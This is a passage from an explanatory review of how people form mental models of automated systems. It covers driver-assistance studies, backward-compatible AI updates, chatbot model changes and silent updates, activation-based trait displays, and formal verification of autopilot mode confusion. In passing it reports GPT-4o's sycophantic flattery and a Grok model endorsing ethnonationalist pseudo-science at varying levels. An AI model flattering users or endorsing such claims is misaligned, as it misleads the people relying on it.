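| Weak knowledge, less confident | 7 | 63% → 52% | 62% → 71% |

The largest group became much more confident while its score declined. Its members had started with better scores than the eight drivers who ended with strong knowledge and less confidence, so the first questionnaire was little help in predicting who would learn.

Some of this pattern comes from how the drivers were sorted into groups. Drivers who happened to do well on the last questionnaire were more likely to be placed in a strong group, so they would seem to have improved. The averages for all 37 drivers do not have this problem and also show confidence growing faster than knowledge.

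We would expect this if drivers corrected their errors only after situations that revealed the car's limits. An uneventful trip gives a driver a reason to feel more confident but no information about those limits. The study does not test this explanation directly, though. The owners reported every week whether the car had done something they did not understand, but Carney and colleagues concluded that their results gave little insight into why some drivers improved and others did not. A direct test would check whether drivers who encountered a particular limit then changed their answers to the question about it.

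After six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator where the ACC failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a vehicle drifting towards the shoulder. Their questionnaire scores did not predict how quickly they reacted, which Carney and colleagues attributed to the small sample. They then added data from an earlier experiment in which they had used extensive training to create a group with strong mental models, alongside a group with weak ones. In the combined data, drivers with higher scores reacted faster in all three situations. This link may partly reflect other differences between the groups, since training can affect how people drive as well as how they answer questions.

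The new owners scored higher on the questionnaire than the weak group but lower than the strong group, which suggests that a short, thorough introduction raised scores more than six months of ownership did. The new owners were slower than the strong group to react to the motorcycle, but the differences in the other two situations were not statistically significant.

### Arranging the encounter

If drivers learn from situations that reveal how a system works, those who meet unusual situations should learn more than those who spend the same time on routine driving. Pradhan and colleagues tested this with 16 drivers who had little or no knowledge of ACC. Each drove in a simulator four times, about a week apart, and met five edge cases (situations at or beyond the system's limits) per session. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to meet only routine cases, such as a slow vehicle ahead,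 or to also meet rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes.

Both groups improved, but the drivers who encountered rare cases scored higher after every session. The others needed all four sessions to reach the level those drivers had reached after one, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the study (2023). Everyone completed the same number of sessions, so the difference probably came from what the drivers encountered rather than how long they drove. The experiment was small, however, and its score combines knowledge with confidence.

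The drivers who encountered rare cases also reported a higher workload and less trust in the system. But in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), an experiment with 26 participants, the drivers' mental models became more accurate after the ACC failed, while their trust stayed the same.

### When the encounter does not teach

An encounter can correct a driver's mental model only if the driver interprets the encounter correctly. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) studied the causes of drivers' errors. Sixteen people drove a Volvo with two kinds of automation on a public highway near Gothenburg. In the Level 2 mode, the car helped with speed and steering, but the driver had to supervise it at all times. In the Level 3 mode, the driver could stop supervising until the car asked for help. This mode was available only on certain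 stretches, and a hidden human driver in the back seat simulated it. The researchers explained both modes beforehand. They combined video and drivers' comments from the roughly 45-minute drive with interviews afterwards.

Drivers made 64 errors. In 37 cases, the driver did something inappropriate, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable. In 25, the driver was confused about the mode, and in two, the driver failed to follow a prompt from the car.

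Each driver used two displays, an older one and one that the team had designed to clarify the modes and the driver's responsibilities. Drivers made about as many errors with the newer display (33) as with the older one (31). Novakazi and colleagues traced most of the errors to drivers' preconceptions or to confusion about what each mode was for. One participant wanted to use Level 3 in the city after reading that it worked well there, although the instructions limited it to highways. Others carried over habits from the cruise control in their own cars.

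The attribution to preconceptions depends on the researchers' judgement, because they assigned each error one main cause even when several overlapped. Regardless of cause, five drivers committed all 37 inappropriate actions, so at least some of them must have repeated the same general kind of mistake. When Level 3 does not switch on, the driver could infer that it is unavailable there, but may instead think that he or she pressed the buttons badly and try again.

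Longer use might have corrected some of these errors. Novakazi and colleagues doubt that time alone would be enough, and point to an earlier seven-month study of new cars in which drivers' prior ideas continued to influence how they used the automation. Carney and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that challenging situations improve drivers' understanding. The two readings are compatible if understanding depends on which situations a driver meets and how the driver interprets them.

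Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, attributes the persistence of such ideas to "perceptual sets", the expectations and past experiences that influence what people notice and ignore. For example, the two drivers who failed to follow the car's instructions had not understood that Level 3 let them stop supervising, and had kept their hands on the wheel. When the car prompted them to press two buttons to take over, they assumed they were holding the wheel incorrectly and moved their hands.

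## What happens to users' expectations when the machine is updated

The drivers in these studies were learning about cars that stayed the same, but a software update can suddenly make a correct belief wrong. AI systems that give advice are convenient for studying this problem because researchers can count the answers that an update changes from right to wrong.

### Better advice, worse decisions

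*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital soon after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may take the wrong action for some of them.

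Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game. Paid players decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A player could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The true answers were random, so players couldn't learn to spot the defects themselves, but they could learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on every object that was both blue and square.

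Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its answers would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, the same as a player who always chose "compute". A player who knew exactly where Marvin went wrong would accept only the correct 80% of answers and earn 3.2 cents per object on average.

After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on kinds of objects it had failed on before. If it had failed on blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. These players did better than players who kept the old version. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. This group did worse than players who kept the old version, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate.

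The payoffs help to explain this. For a player with perfect knowledge of Marvin's errors, the update raises earnings from 3.2 to 3.4 cents per object, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. A single wrong acceptance costs 16 cents, more than that entire gain. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes decisions. With a smaller penalty, the same update might have helped.

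The harm was also partly temporary, because performance levelled off again once players had learned the new pattern. They could learn it because the game showed them what they had earned after every object. Many real advisers offer no such feedback, and the doctor in the example might wait a month to find out whether a patient came back. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 128 students talked to an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. Without feedback, the students' reliance on its advice did not change systematically in any of the three groups. In an earlier experiment with feedback, reliance on the different assistants diverged. Users without feedback may therefore never recover from an incompatible update the way Marvin's players did.

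### Measuring compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people, calling an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. A developer with thousands of users can't find out what each of them trusts, so Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter condition, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. An update that meets this condition is compatible with every possible mental model.

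Few updates meet it completely. The *compatibility score* measures how close an update comes:

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

Here h₁ is the old version and h₂ is the new one. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new version on 90, but the new version is wrong on 8 of the 80 cases the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
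|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The score is 72/80 = 0.9, which is close to the lowest possible for an update this accurate. The new version makes only 10 errors, so even if all of them fell on cases the old version got right, the score would be 70/80 = 0.875. A score of 0.9 would mean something quite different for an update that did not improve accuracy, so developers should read the score alongside the accuracy of both versions.

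An update's effect on a user depends on what the user believed about the old version. Suppose a user knew exactly which cases the old version got right, accepted its advice on those 80 and worked out the other 20 without help. If the user keeps doing this, the update causes eight mistakes and brings no benefit, because all 18 improvements are in cases where the user ignores the advice. Even a perfectly compatible update would not help this user until they learned to trust the adviser in more cases. But someone who had never trusted the old version on those eight cases would lose nothing.

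### Training a compatible update

Bansal and colleagues tested how much compatibility ordinary training produces without aiming for it. They trained an old version of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000. They did this for three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a patient would die in hospital and whether a borrower would fail to repay. They used two kinds of classifier and averaged the results over 500 runs.

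The new version performed better every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a simple classifier that predicted deaths in hospital. Its performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet it failed on 60% of the cases the old version had got right. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is a drastic change, so a routine update might score higher.

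To produce more compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues changed the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. The usual loss for a yes-or-no question is

L = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and *p* is the probability of "yes" according to the new version. The loss is large when the new version gives the true answer a low probability. They added a second term, which they call dissonance:

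L_c = L + λD, where D = L if the old version was right and D = 0 if it was wrong

The developer chooses the weight λ. Suppose the true answer is yes and the new version gives it a probability of 0.3, so L = −ln 0.3 = 1.20. If the old version also got this case wrong, the total loss is still 1.20. If the old version got it right and λ is 2, the total is 1.20 + 2 × 1.20 = 3.60. In effect, each case the old version got right has 1 + λ times the weight in training of a case it got wrong.

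Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old version's probabilities, either on all cases or only where the old version was right. Both worked less well, because the old version had learned from little data and its probabilities were poor examples to copy. Imitating it on all cases also pushes the new version towards the old mistakes.

As λ rose, the classifiers at first became more compatible with little loss of performance. Beyond about the middle of the range, further gains in compatibility came with larger losses. A developer can therefore avoid some new errors with almost no loss of performance, but usually can't avoid all of them without giving up much of the update's improvement.

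The game showed that incompatible updates can hurt people's decisions. The retraining experiment, which involved no users, showed that developers can make updates more compatible. Neither experiment tested whether people make better decisions with an adviser trained this way.

### Compatibility for one user

The compatibility score treats all new errors alike, but a user may encounter only some of them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face and uses an AI system to tell whether they are cancerous. An update raises the system's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on faces to 60%. The doctor may stop trusting the system, even though it is now much better on the rest of the body, or may not notice the drop and keep trusting it on faces.

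Martinez and colleagues therefore give extra weight in training to the kinds of case that the user has met before. Their training objective has four parts:

(1 − λ)(*w*₁ × all cases + *w*₂ × the user's cases) + λ(*w*₃ × all old successes + *w*₄ × old successes among the user's cases)

Each "case" here stands for the loss on that case. Setting *w*₁ and *w*₃ to 1 and the others to 0 gives the method of Bansal and colleagues, except that λ divides the weight differently. For each user, Martinez and colleagues tried eight other combinations of zeros and ones and chose the one that worked best on that user's held-out cases. To compare methods, they plotted accuracy against compatibility and measured the area under the curve.

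Martinez and colleagues tested the method on records from two online learning systems, using the classifier to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly. Across ten students in each data set, the area under the curve improved by an average of 22.7% and 21.3%. It improved by 307% for one student, but the median gains were only about 10% and 4%, and in each data set the predictions for three of the ten students were worse than with the ordinary method. When the researchers personalised for groups instead of individuals, the average gains were smaller, at 12.7% and 4.7%, perhaps because a group resembles the whole data set more than an individual does.

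The method assumes that a user's future cases will resemble past ones, and Martinez and colleagues shuffled each student's history to ensure this. In practice, a doctor who moved to another clinic could end up with an adviser that avoids new errors on the kinds of patients the doctor used to see, rather than on current ones. The method also needs a fairly long history to learn from.

A more basic problem is that a history shows which cases a user has seen, but not what the user believes about the adviser. Two doctors can see the same patients and trust the system on different ones. The students in these records were not taking the classifier's advice, so the results show that developers can tailor an update to a person's cases, but not that they can tailor it to a person's mental model.

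### Updates to cars

Carmakers can now send new driving software to cars remotely through over-the-air updates. An update can change how the car steers or brakes, what the driver has to do, and how often the system makes mistakes. In a University of Iowa dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) measured drivers' understanding of a new system separately from their confidence in that understanding.

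The effects of first-hand experience depended on what the new system did. Drivers who had experienced a system that warns of collisions or intervenes to prevent them were more confident than other drivers but understood the system no better. Those who had experienced a system that helps to control the car understood it better than others did, but were not necessarily more confident.

One possible explanation is that a collision system acts only in rare situations, so drivers learn little about its rules from a drive, while a system that helps control the car gives them something to observe most of the time. This would fit the earlier finding that drivers learn mainly from the situations they meet. It also suggests that a carmaker should not rely on drivers' confidence, or on a short trial drive, to tell whether an update needs explaining.

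Kim also studied how knowledge of a familiar system carries over to a new one. Shared features were associated with better understanding, while inconsistencies between the two systems were associated with difficulty. The unchanged parts of an updated car therefore help drivers understand it, but its familiar appearance may also encourage them to apply a rule that no longer holds. The pilots in the earlier example would make the same kind of mistake if they carried the 64-knot rule over to a newer aircraft.

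### Moving to a new language model

Chatbot users form expectations about how to ask for things as well as when to believe the answers. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how people ask, using about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with a public chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please", "can you" or "I need". Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of task, but within about five conversations they settled on an average of two to four kinds of wording.

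The site offered the language model GPT-3.5 from the beginning and added the newer GPT-4 about six months later, so Zhu and colleagues could study 246 people who had more than three conversations with each model. They used a program to turn each wording into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between each pair, where identical wordings have a distance of zero. The distances among a person's last few conversations with GPT-3.5 were mostly close to zero. The distances between those conversations and the same person's first few with GPT-4 centred between 0.1 and 0.2, similar to the distances among a new user's first conversations. The increase was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000002).

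Zhu and colleagues conclude that people start exploring again when they get a new model. Their comparison clearly shows that people's wording changed, but the result would be much the same if each person had adopted one new phrase on the first day and kept it. Comparing each person's first GPT-4 conversations with one another would test exploration better. These people also chose to switch to GPT-4, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of task. Zhu and colleagues found in the same study that wording depends on the task, so new tasks could explain some of the change.

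Users had less choice in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), many protested under the hashtag #keep4o and called its successors "cold" and "robotic", and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined posts from the protest. Some people had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks, refining their prompts and building work routines around its output, and lost the benefit of that effort. Others missed its personality or objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Posts under a protest hashtag come mostly from people who are upset, so they can't show how common these losses were.

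The compatibility score would miss most of them because it counts only right and wrong answers, and a correct reply that is curt or in a different format can also break a routine. In principle, a developer could replace "right" in the formula with "acceptable to this user", but would then have to know what each user finds acceptable. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found in discussions on Reddit that reactions also differ between releases and companies, so a developer can't assume that one group of users will react like another.

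### Changes that nobody announces

The users of GPT-4o at least knew that the model had changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change, made without public disclosure, that materially affects the behaviour users see. The company may have retrained the model, or changed a safety filter, the rules for choosing which model answers a question, or the chat interface. Any of these changes can make a user's mental model inaccurate, including those that leave the underlying model the same.

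*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes how, in October 2025, researchers repeatedly gave xAI's Grok 4 a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science and recorded how far it endorsed the idea. On the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, with no documented change of version, they were all between 70 and 75. Programmers using the model's programming interface would have seen no change, as the average there was 24.8 both times.

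Some changes last only a few days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports daily tests in which several chatbots answered the same questions. On some days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor's release. The daily repetition let the researchers confirm such changes statistically. Ordinary users rarely repeat a question often enough to tell a change from the normal variation in a chatbot's answers.

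Users who do notice something may explain it wrongly. Many chatbots run on a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the company that users normally don't see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users may mistake the effects of these instructions for fixed characteristics of the model. The company can rewrite the instructions at any time, as xAI did repeatedly within one week for its "Ask Grok" function. If a user had concluded that the model is blunt when the prompt was making it blunt, that conclusion could be wrong the next day.

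Users can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a change in themselves to the machine. People regularly complain that a chatbot "got dumber", which could be because the company changed the product or because better models raised people's standards. To separate these explanations, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines whether verdicts on unchanged models shifted across 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, in which people judged answers before they saw the models' names. It concludes that standards rose. The complaints may still be right in some cases, since other researchers have found that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than in March.

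There is less evidence about how users explain a specific silent update than there is that such updates occur. A direct study would compare a log of the changes a company made with what its users believed was happening at the time.

### Drift within a conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can also change between one message and the next, sometimes because a different model takes over. In a post cited in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI told users that the system may switch models mid-chat when a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics. Behaviour can drift even when the model stays the same, because the whole conversation so far influences the next reply.

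Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tried to show this drift to users as it happened. They chose a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for empathy, the researchers had the model answer 40 questions, once with instructions to be empathetic and once with instructions to be unempathetic. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other to get a list of numbers, **v**.

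During a chat, they took the activations **a** at the end of the user's latest message and calculated a score:

*s* = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

The score is high when the activations resemble the empathetic pattern and low when they resemble its opposite. It is available before the chatbot begins to reply, so the display can update immediately. After rescaling, 1 means the strongest empathy and −1 the strongest lack of empathy.

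In the experiment, 246 people each chatted for ten minutes with an ordinary assistant and ten minutes with a role-playing character, in varying order. Nobody saw the scores in the first chat. In the second, 81 people saw no scores, 85 saw a chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and 80 saw a chart that changed after every message, along with a graph of past changes. Afterwards, everyone rated the chatbot on the six traits. Karny and colleagues compared these ratings with the average scores over the whole conversation.

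In the first chat, talking to the chatbot did not help people judge it. Their typical error for the assistant was 0.57 when they predicted its traits from its instructions and 0.64 when they rated it after the conversation. In the second chat, people with either chart made errors about 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people with none. The changing chart was better than the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations (p = 0.037). The benefit was mainly with the role-playing character, whose behaviour was harder to predict.

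The charts also affected confidence. People who saw one did not become more confident, whereas people who never saw one rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale by the end of the experiment, although they had not become more accurate. Similarly, the new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control gained confidence faster than knowledge over six months.

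How much the charts improved people's mental models depends on whether the scores are the right standard. One participant ignored the changing chart, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". This rating counted as a large error because the internal empathy score was negative on every turn. But the replies did read as supportive, and a user who wants to know how a chatbot will treat people may reasonably judge it by what it writes. Karny and colleagues had found that the scores closely matched instructions designed to produce different levels of each trait, but this does not show which measure is better when the text and the score disagree.

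The participants with charts had also seen the numbers that the researchers used to score their answers. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy these numbers, because they had to judge the conversation as a whole. That is fair, since the chart kept changing, but people can estimate the average of a changing chart without understanding why it changes. Asking participants to predict the effect of a new message, with the chart switched off, would be a stronger test of their mental models.

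### Keeping the old behaviour or explaining the new

Developers can try to preserve the behaviour that users expect, or they can tell users what has changed. Preserving it requires no effort from users, which is a great advantage when they are busy or updates are frequent. But it makes a classifier less accurate than it could be, and the loss grows steeply as the developer tries to eliminate the last new errors.

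For a language model, the simplest way to preserve behaviour is to keep the old model available, as *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* recommends during transitions. The company then has to run and maintain several models, and the old one keeps its faults. OpenAI described GPT-5 as less sycophantic than its predecessor, but Zhu and colleagues note that some people had valued GPT-4o for its effusive style. Keeping that style would also have kept the flattery. And keeping the old model in the menu doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way if the company can still change the system prompt, as the Grok case shows.

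As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest adapting a new model to the ways people already write prompts. Users would still benefit from what they had learned about prompting, although some answers could change. This would not help users whose expectations are about the answers themselves.

Telling users what changed lets the developer keep the full improvement, but it takes users' time and attention. Bansal and colleagues doubt that people can retrain after every update if updates are frequent. An update can also change a classifier's errors in so many scattered cases that nobody can write a readable summary of the changes. Bansal and colleagues consider showing the adviser's confidence in each answer instead, so that users needn't remember where it fails, but warn that classifiers' confidence is often unreliable.

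A notice that says only "we have updated the model" is easy to write, but it may increase trust more than understanding. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which such a notice helped repair trust after failures, and another in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. For the doctor with elderly patients, more trust without more information would be harmful. A useful notice would say, "Check the advice on patients over 75, which is now less reliable."

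The two approaches work better together. In the example with 100 cases, a developer could train the new version to make two new errors instead of eight, though this might reduce its overall accuracy, and then warn users about those two. The developer would still have to tell users about the improvements, because people who have learned to ignore the adviser in certain cases will otherwise keep ignoring it.

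That notice is easiest to write when the machine follows explicit rules, as an autopilot does, because a computer can then compare the old rules with the new ones.

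## Comparing the operator's model with the machine as state machines

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), by Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, describes a method for comparing a machine with its operator's mental model when both are written as state machines. The comparison works the same way whether the two differ because the operator forgot a rule or the manufacturer changed one.

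### Running the two models together

The analyst first draws the machine model, with every state and transition that matters for the operator's task, and then sorts the states into the groups the operator has to tell apart. These groups may be modes, or just the states that are legal in the task and the states that are not.

Next, the analyst marks which events the operator can perceive. The operator perceives and recognises an *observed* event. The operator cannot tell a *masked* event from some other event, for example when the same chime announces two different mode changes. A *hidden* event gives the operator no sign. The analyst then draws the operator model, which contains the states and transitions that the operator believes the machine has. This model may come from a manual, a training course or research on operators' errors.

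The *composite model* runs the machine and the operator's model together. Each of its states pairs the machine's actual state with the state the operator thinks it is in. An observed event moves both halves. With a masked event, the machine's half follows what really happened and the operator's half follows what it looked like. A hidden event moves only the machine's half. The computer tries every event the machine allows from the starting pair, then does the same from each new pair until it finds no more.

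The analyst then checks the pairs for error states and blocking states. In an *error state*, the halves of the pair belong to different groups, so the operator is wrong about the mode or about whether the machine is in a legal state. In a *blocking state*, an event can occur that the operator thinks is impossible. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes a crash that killed 87 people and probably began with an error state. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute.

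In a small worked example based on the altitude hold switch, the machine model has three modes: vertical speed (here, a descent), altitude hold and glideslope. Pressing the switch engages altitude hold except in glideslope mode. The operator model is the same except that it lacks this exception. Besides the switch press, there are two observed events: the autopilot captures the radio beam, and the altimeter shows the altitude falling.

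| Autopilot's mode / pilot's belief | Pilot presses switch | Autopilot captures beam | Altitude falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed / vertical speed | Altitude hold / altitude hold | Glideslope / glideslope | No change |
| Altitude hold / altitude hold | No change | Glideslope / glideslope | Cannot happen |
| Glideslope / glideslope | Glideslope / altitude hold | Cannot happen | No change |
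| Glideslope / altitude hold | No change | Cannot happen | Happens, but the pilot thinks it cannot |

Three modes on each side could form nine pairs, but the search reaches only these four. The last is an error state, and the shortest trace (sequence of events) to it is "autopilot captures beam, pilot presses switch". It is also a blocking state, because the aircraft continues down the beam while the pilot's model has no arrow for a falling altitude. If the analyst restores the lost condition, pressing the switch leaves the third pair unchanged, and the search ends with three matched pairs and no errors.

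A pilot who knows every rule can still end up in the same error state. Suppose the aircraft is holding altitude and the pilot does not notice the autopilot capture the glideslope beam. The capture is then a hidden event, so the autopilot's half of the composite state changes to glideslope while the pilot's half stays at altitude hold. The composite model therefore covers both wrong rules and wrong beliefs about the current mode. It doesn't give the probability of an error or how long the error lasts, and a pilot who looks at the mode display may correct it within a second.

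### An altitude that the pilot cannot see

Degani and Heymann's autopilot case study concerns a surprise that an airline crew reported in 1989. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when a controller cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, and neither pilot noticed. It had reached 28,500 feet by the time the controller asked for its altitude.

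Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, rebuilt the case from their descriptions and checked it by computer. The case involves the Boeing 737's autopilot, which enters a capture mode as the aircraft nears the selected altitude and levels it off gently. If the pilot selects a different altitude during the capture, the result depends on the altitude at which the capture began.

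Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet, the capture begins at 25,000, and the pilot selects a new altitude while passing 26,000. If the new altitude is above 25,000 feet, the autopilot flies to it, even if that means descending. If the new altitude is below 25,000, the aircraft climbs without limit.

Rushby tested two mental models against this behaviour. A pilot who has seen only common cases might conclude that the autopilot always goes to the selected altitude. The training manual implies instead that the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and levels off only if the new altitude is still ahead of the aircraft.

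| New altitude selected | What the autopilot does | Pilot's rule from experience | Rule implied by the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs to it and levels off | Correct | Correct |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs to it and levels off | Correct | Correct |
| 25,500 feet | Descends to it and levels off | Correct | Wrong: predicts a climb without limit |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit | Wrong: predicts a descent to it | Correct |

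Rushby reduced altitude to 11 levels to keep the search small. The computer explored a few hundred states in a fraction of a second and returned a trace that matched the 1989 incident. After Rushby replaced the pilot's rule with the one in the manual, the computer returned the opposite kind of trace, in which the aircraft levels off when the pilot expects it to keep climbing.

No other rule would do better, because the cockpit doesn't show where the capture began. In theory, a pilot could watch for the mode change and note the altimeter reading, but Rushby thought this unrealistic in normal flying. The crew had suggested that the autopilot should never climb above the last assigned altitude when the pilot selects a lower one. That would have prevented the incident, but Rushby doubted it would make the autopilot's behaviour easy to predict. Rushby proposed either a light that comes on whenever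 the aircraft is going to level off, or a redesign in which the autopilot always goes to the newly selected altitude.

### What an accurate mental model has to predict

Degani and Heymann's test is whether the operator can predict the machine's next mode. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, use a broader test, which they call *full control*. They divide events into commands, which the operator gives; observations, which the machine produces and the operator perceives; and internal actions, which are hidden. A mental model *H* allows full control of a machine *S* if, after every trace σ of commands and observations that both can follow,

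Aᶜ(*s*) = Aᶜ(*h*) and Aᵒ(*s*) ⊆ Aᵒ(*h*)

Here *s* is any state the machine may be in after σ, and *h* is the state the operator thinks it is in. Aᶜ and Aᵒ are the sets of commands and observations possible in a state, including those that become possible only after an internal action. In words, the operator always knows exactly which commands are possible and expects every observation that can occur, and possibly others.

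In the altitude hold example, let σ be "autopilot captures beam, pilot presses switch". Pressing the switch is the only possible command in both the autopilot and the pilot's model, so the first condition holds. The possible observations are {altitude falls} in the autopilot and {autopilot captures beam} in the pilot's model. The first set is not included in the second, so the pilot does not have full control.

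The two conditions treat commands and observations differently. *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) explains why, using a coffee machine as an example.

| Mismatch | Example | Compatible with full control? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine produces an observation that the operator does not expect | The machine signals that it is empty | No |
| The operator expects an observation that never comes | The customer is ready to accept a free coffee | Yes |
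| The machine accepts a command that the operator does not know about | The customer does not realise that the machine will take a coin | No |
| The operator gives a command that the machine does not accept | The customer tries to insert a second coin | No |

Degani and Heymann call the first mismatch a *blocking state*. They call the last one an *augmenting state* because the operator's model adds something that the machine lacks. The unknown command doesn't surprise the operator, but it keeps them from using everything the machine can do. Combéfis also describes a looser version of full control that permits unknown commands.

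An operator can satisfy the condition on observations by treating too many observations as possible. In the altitude hold example, the pilot can press the switch in every mode, so the possible commands never change. A mental model with a single state, in which the pilot can always press the switch and anything may happen next, therefore allows full control. A pilot with this model would never be surprised, but would not know how to hold an altitude. To rule out such models, the analyst has to add a requirement, and Combéfis does so by checking separately whether the operator can always keep track of the mode.

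For some machines, no mental model allows full control. Suppose a machine accepts two commands at first, and then an internal action makes one of them unavailable. The operator can't perceive this change, so no mental model can list the right commands both before and after it. A full-control model exists if, after any trace, all the states the machine might be in accept the same commands. The analyst can check this by running the machine model alongside a copy of itself.

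### The smallest model that works

A complete machine model would satisfy the definition, but nobody could learn a model with thousands of states. Combéfis and colleagues therefore have a computer generate the smallest mental model that allows full control. A company could base a manual or a training course on this smaller model.

One algorithm merges states that the operator can treat alike. Two states are compatible if, after any trace possible from both, the machine accepts the same commands. Their observations may differ, because an operator can be prepared for either. The algorithm can't merge every compatible pair. For example, state C may be compatible with both B and D while B and D are incompatible with each other, so C can be merged with only one of them. Another algorithm learns the model from answers to questions about sequences of events, a technique that is also useful after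 a machine has changed.

They tested the method on a prototype of part of the Boeing 777's autopilot, built with a NASA design tool. One small fragment, in which the pilot turns a knob to select a speed between 248 and 252 knots, has nine states. The smallest mental model of it has five, one for each speed, because at each end of the range the knob turns only one way. If the display shows the selected speed, the pilot doesn't have to remember it, and a single state with two rules is enough. The pilot can turn the knob up when the speed is below 252 knots and down when it is above 248.

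A larger fragment, which combined the control of speed and direction, had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions. The algorithm reduced these to 25 and 180. When Combéfis made nearly all the variables visible to the pilot, the model needed only one state, but the number of transitions rose to 10,270. A machine with few states is not necessarily easy to operate, because although this pilot would have nothing to remember, he or she would have to interpret 1,425 different combinations of displayed values.

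The check for modes found a possible confusion in the speed control. After the pilot pressed the speed knob, the autopilot could be holding the current speed or maintaining a target speed, and it could switch from the first mode to the second with no visible sign. Combéfis traced the problem to one column of a table in the prototype and suggested displaying a variable that distinguishes the two modes.

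The full prototype, with 38 tables of rules, was too large to analyse. Each added variable multiplies the number of states, so ten variables with five values each can produce nearly 10 million combinations. The fragments therefore limited speed to five values. The larger fragment used four of the tables and allowed five values for the target direction.

Such cuts can remove the behaviour that matters. If a variable runs from −180 to 180 and the analyst keeps only the values from 0 to 25, every rule that applies to negative values disappears, so finding no surprises in the fragment doesn't guarantee that the whole autopilot has none. The analyst could instead group the values into negative, zero and positive, but this can introduce sequences of events that the real machine never produces, which can cause false alarms.

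### Surprise as a failed refinement

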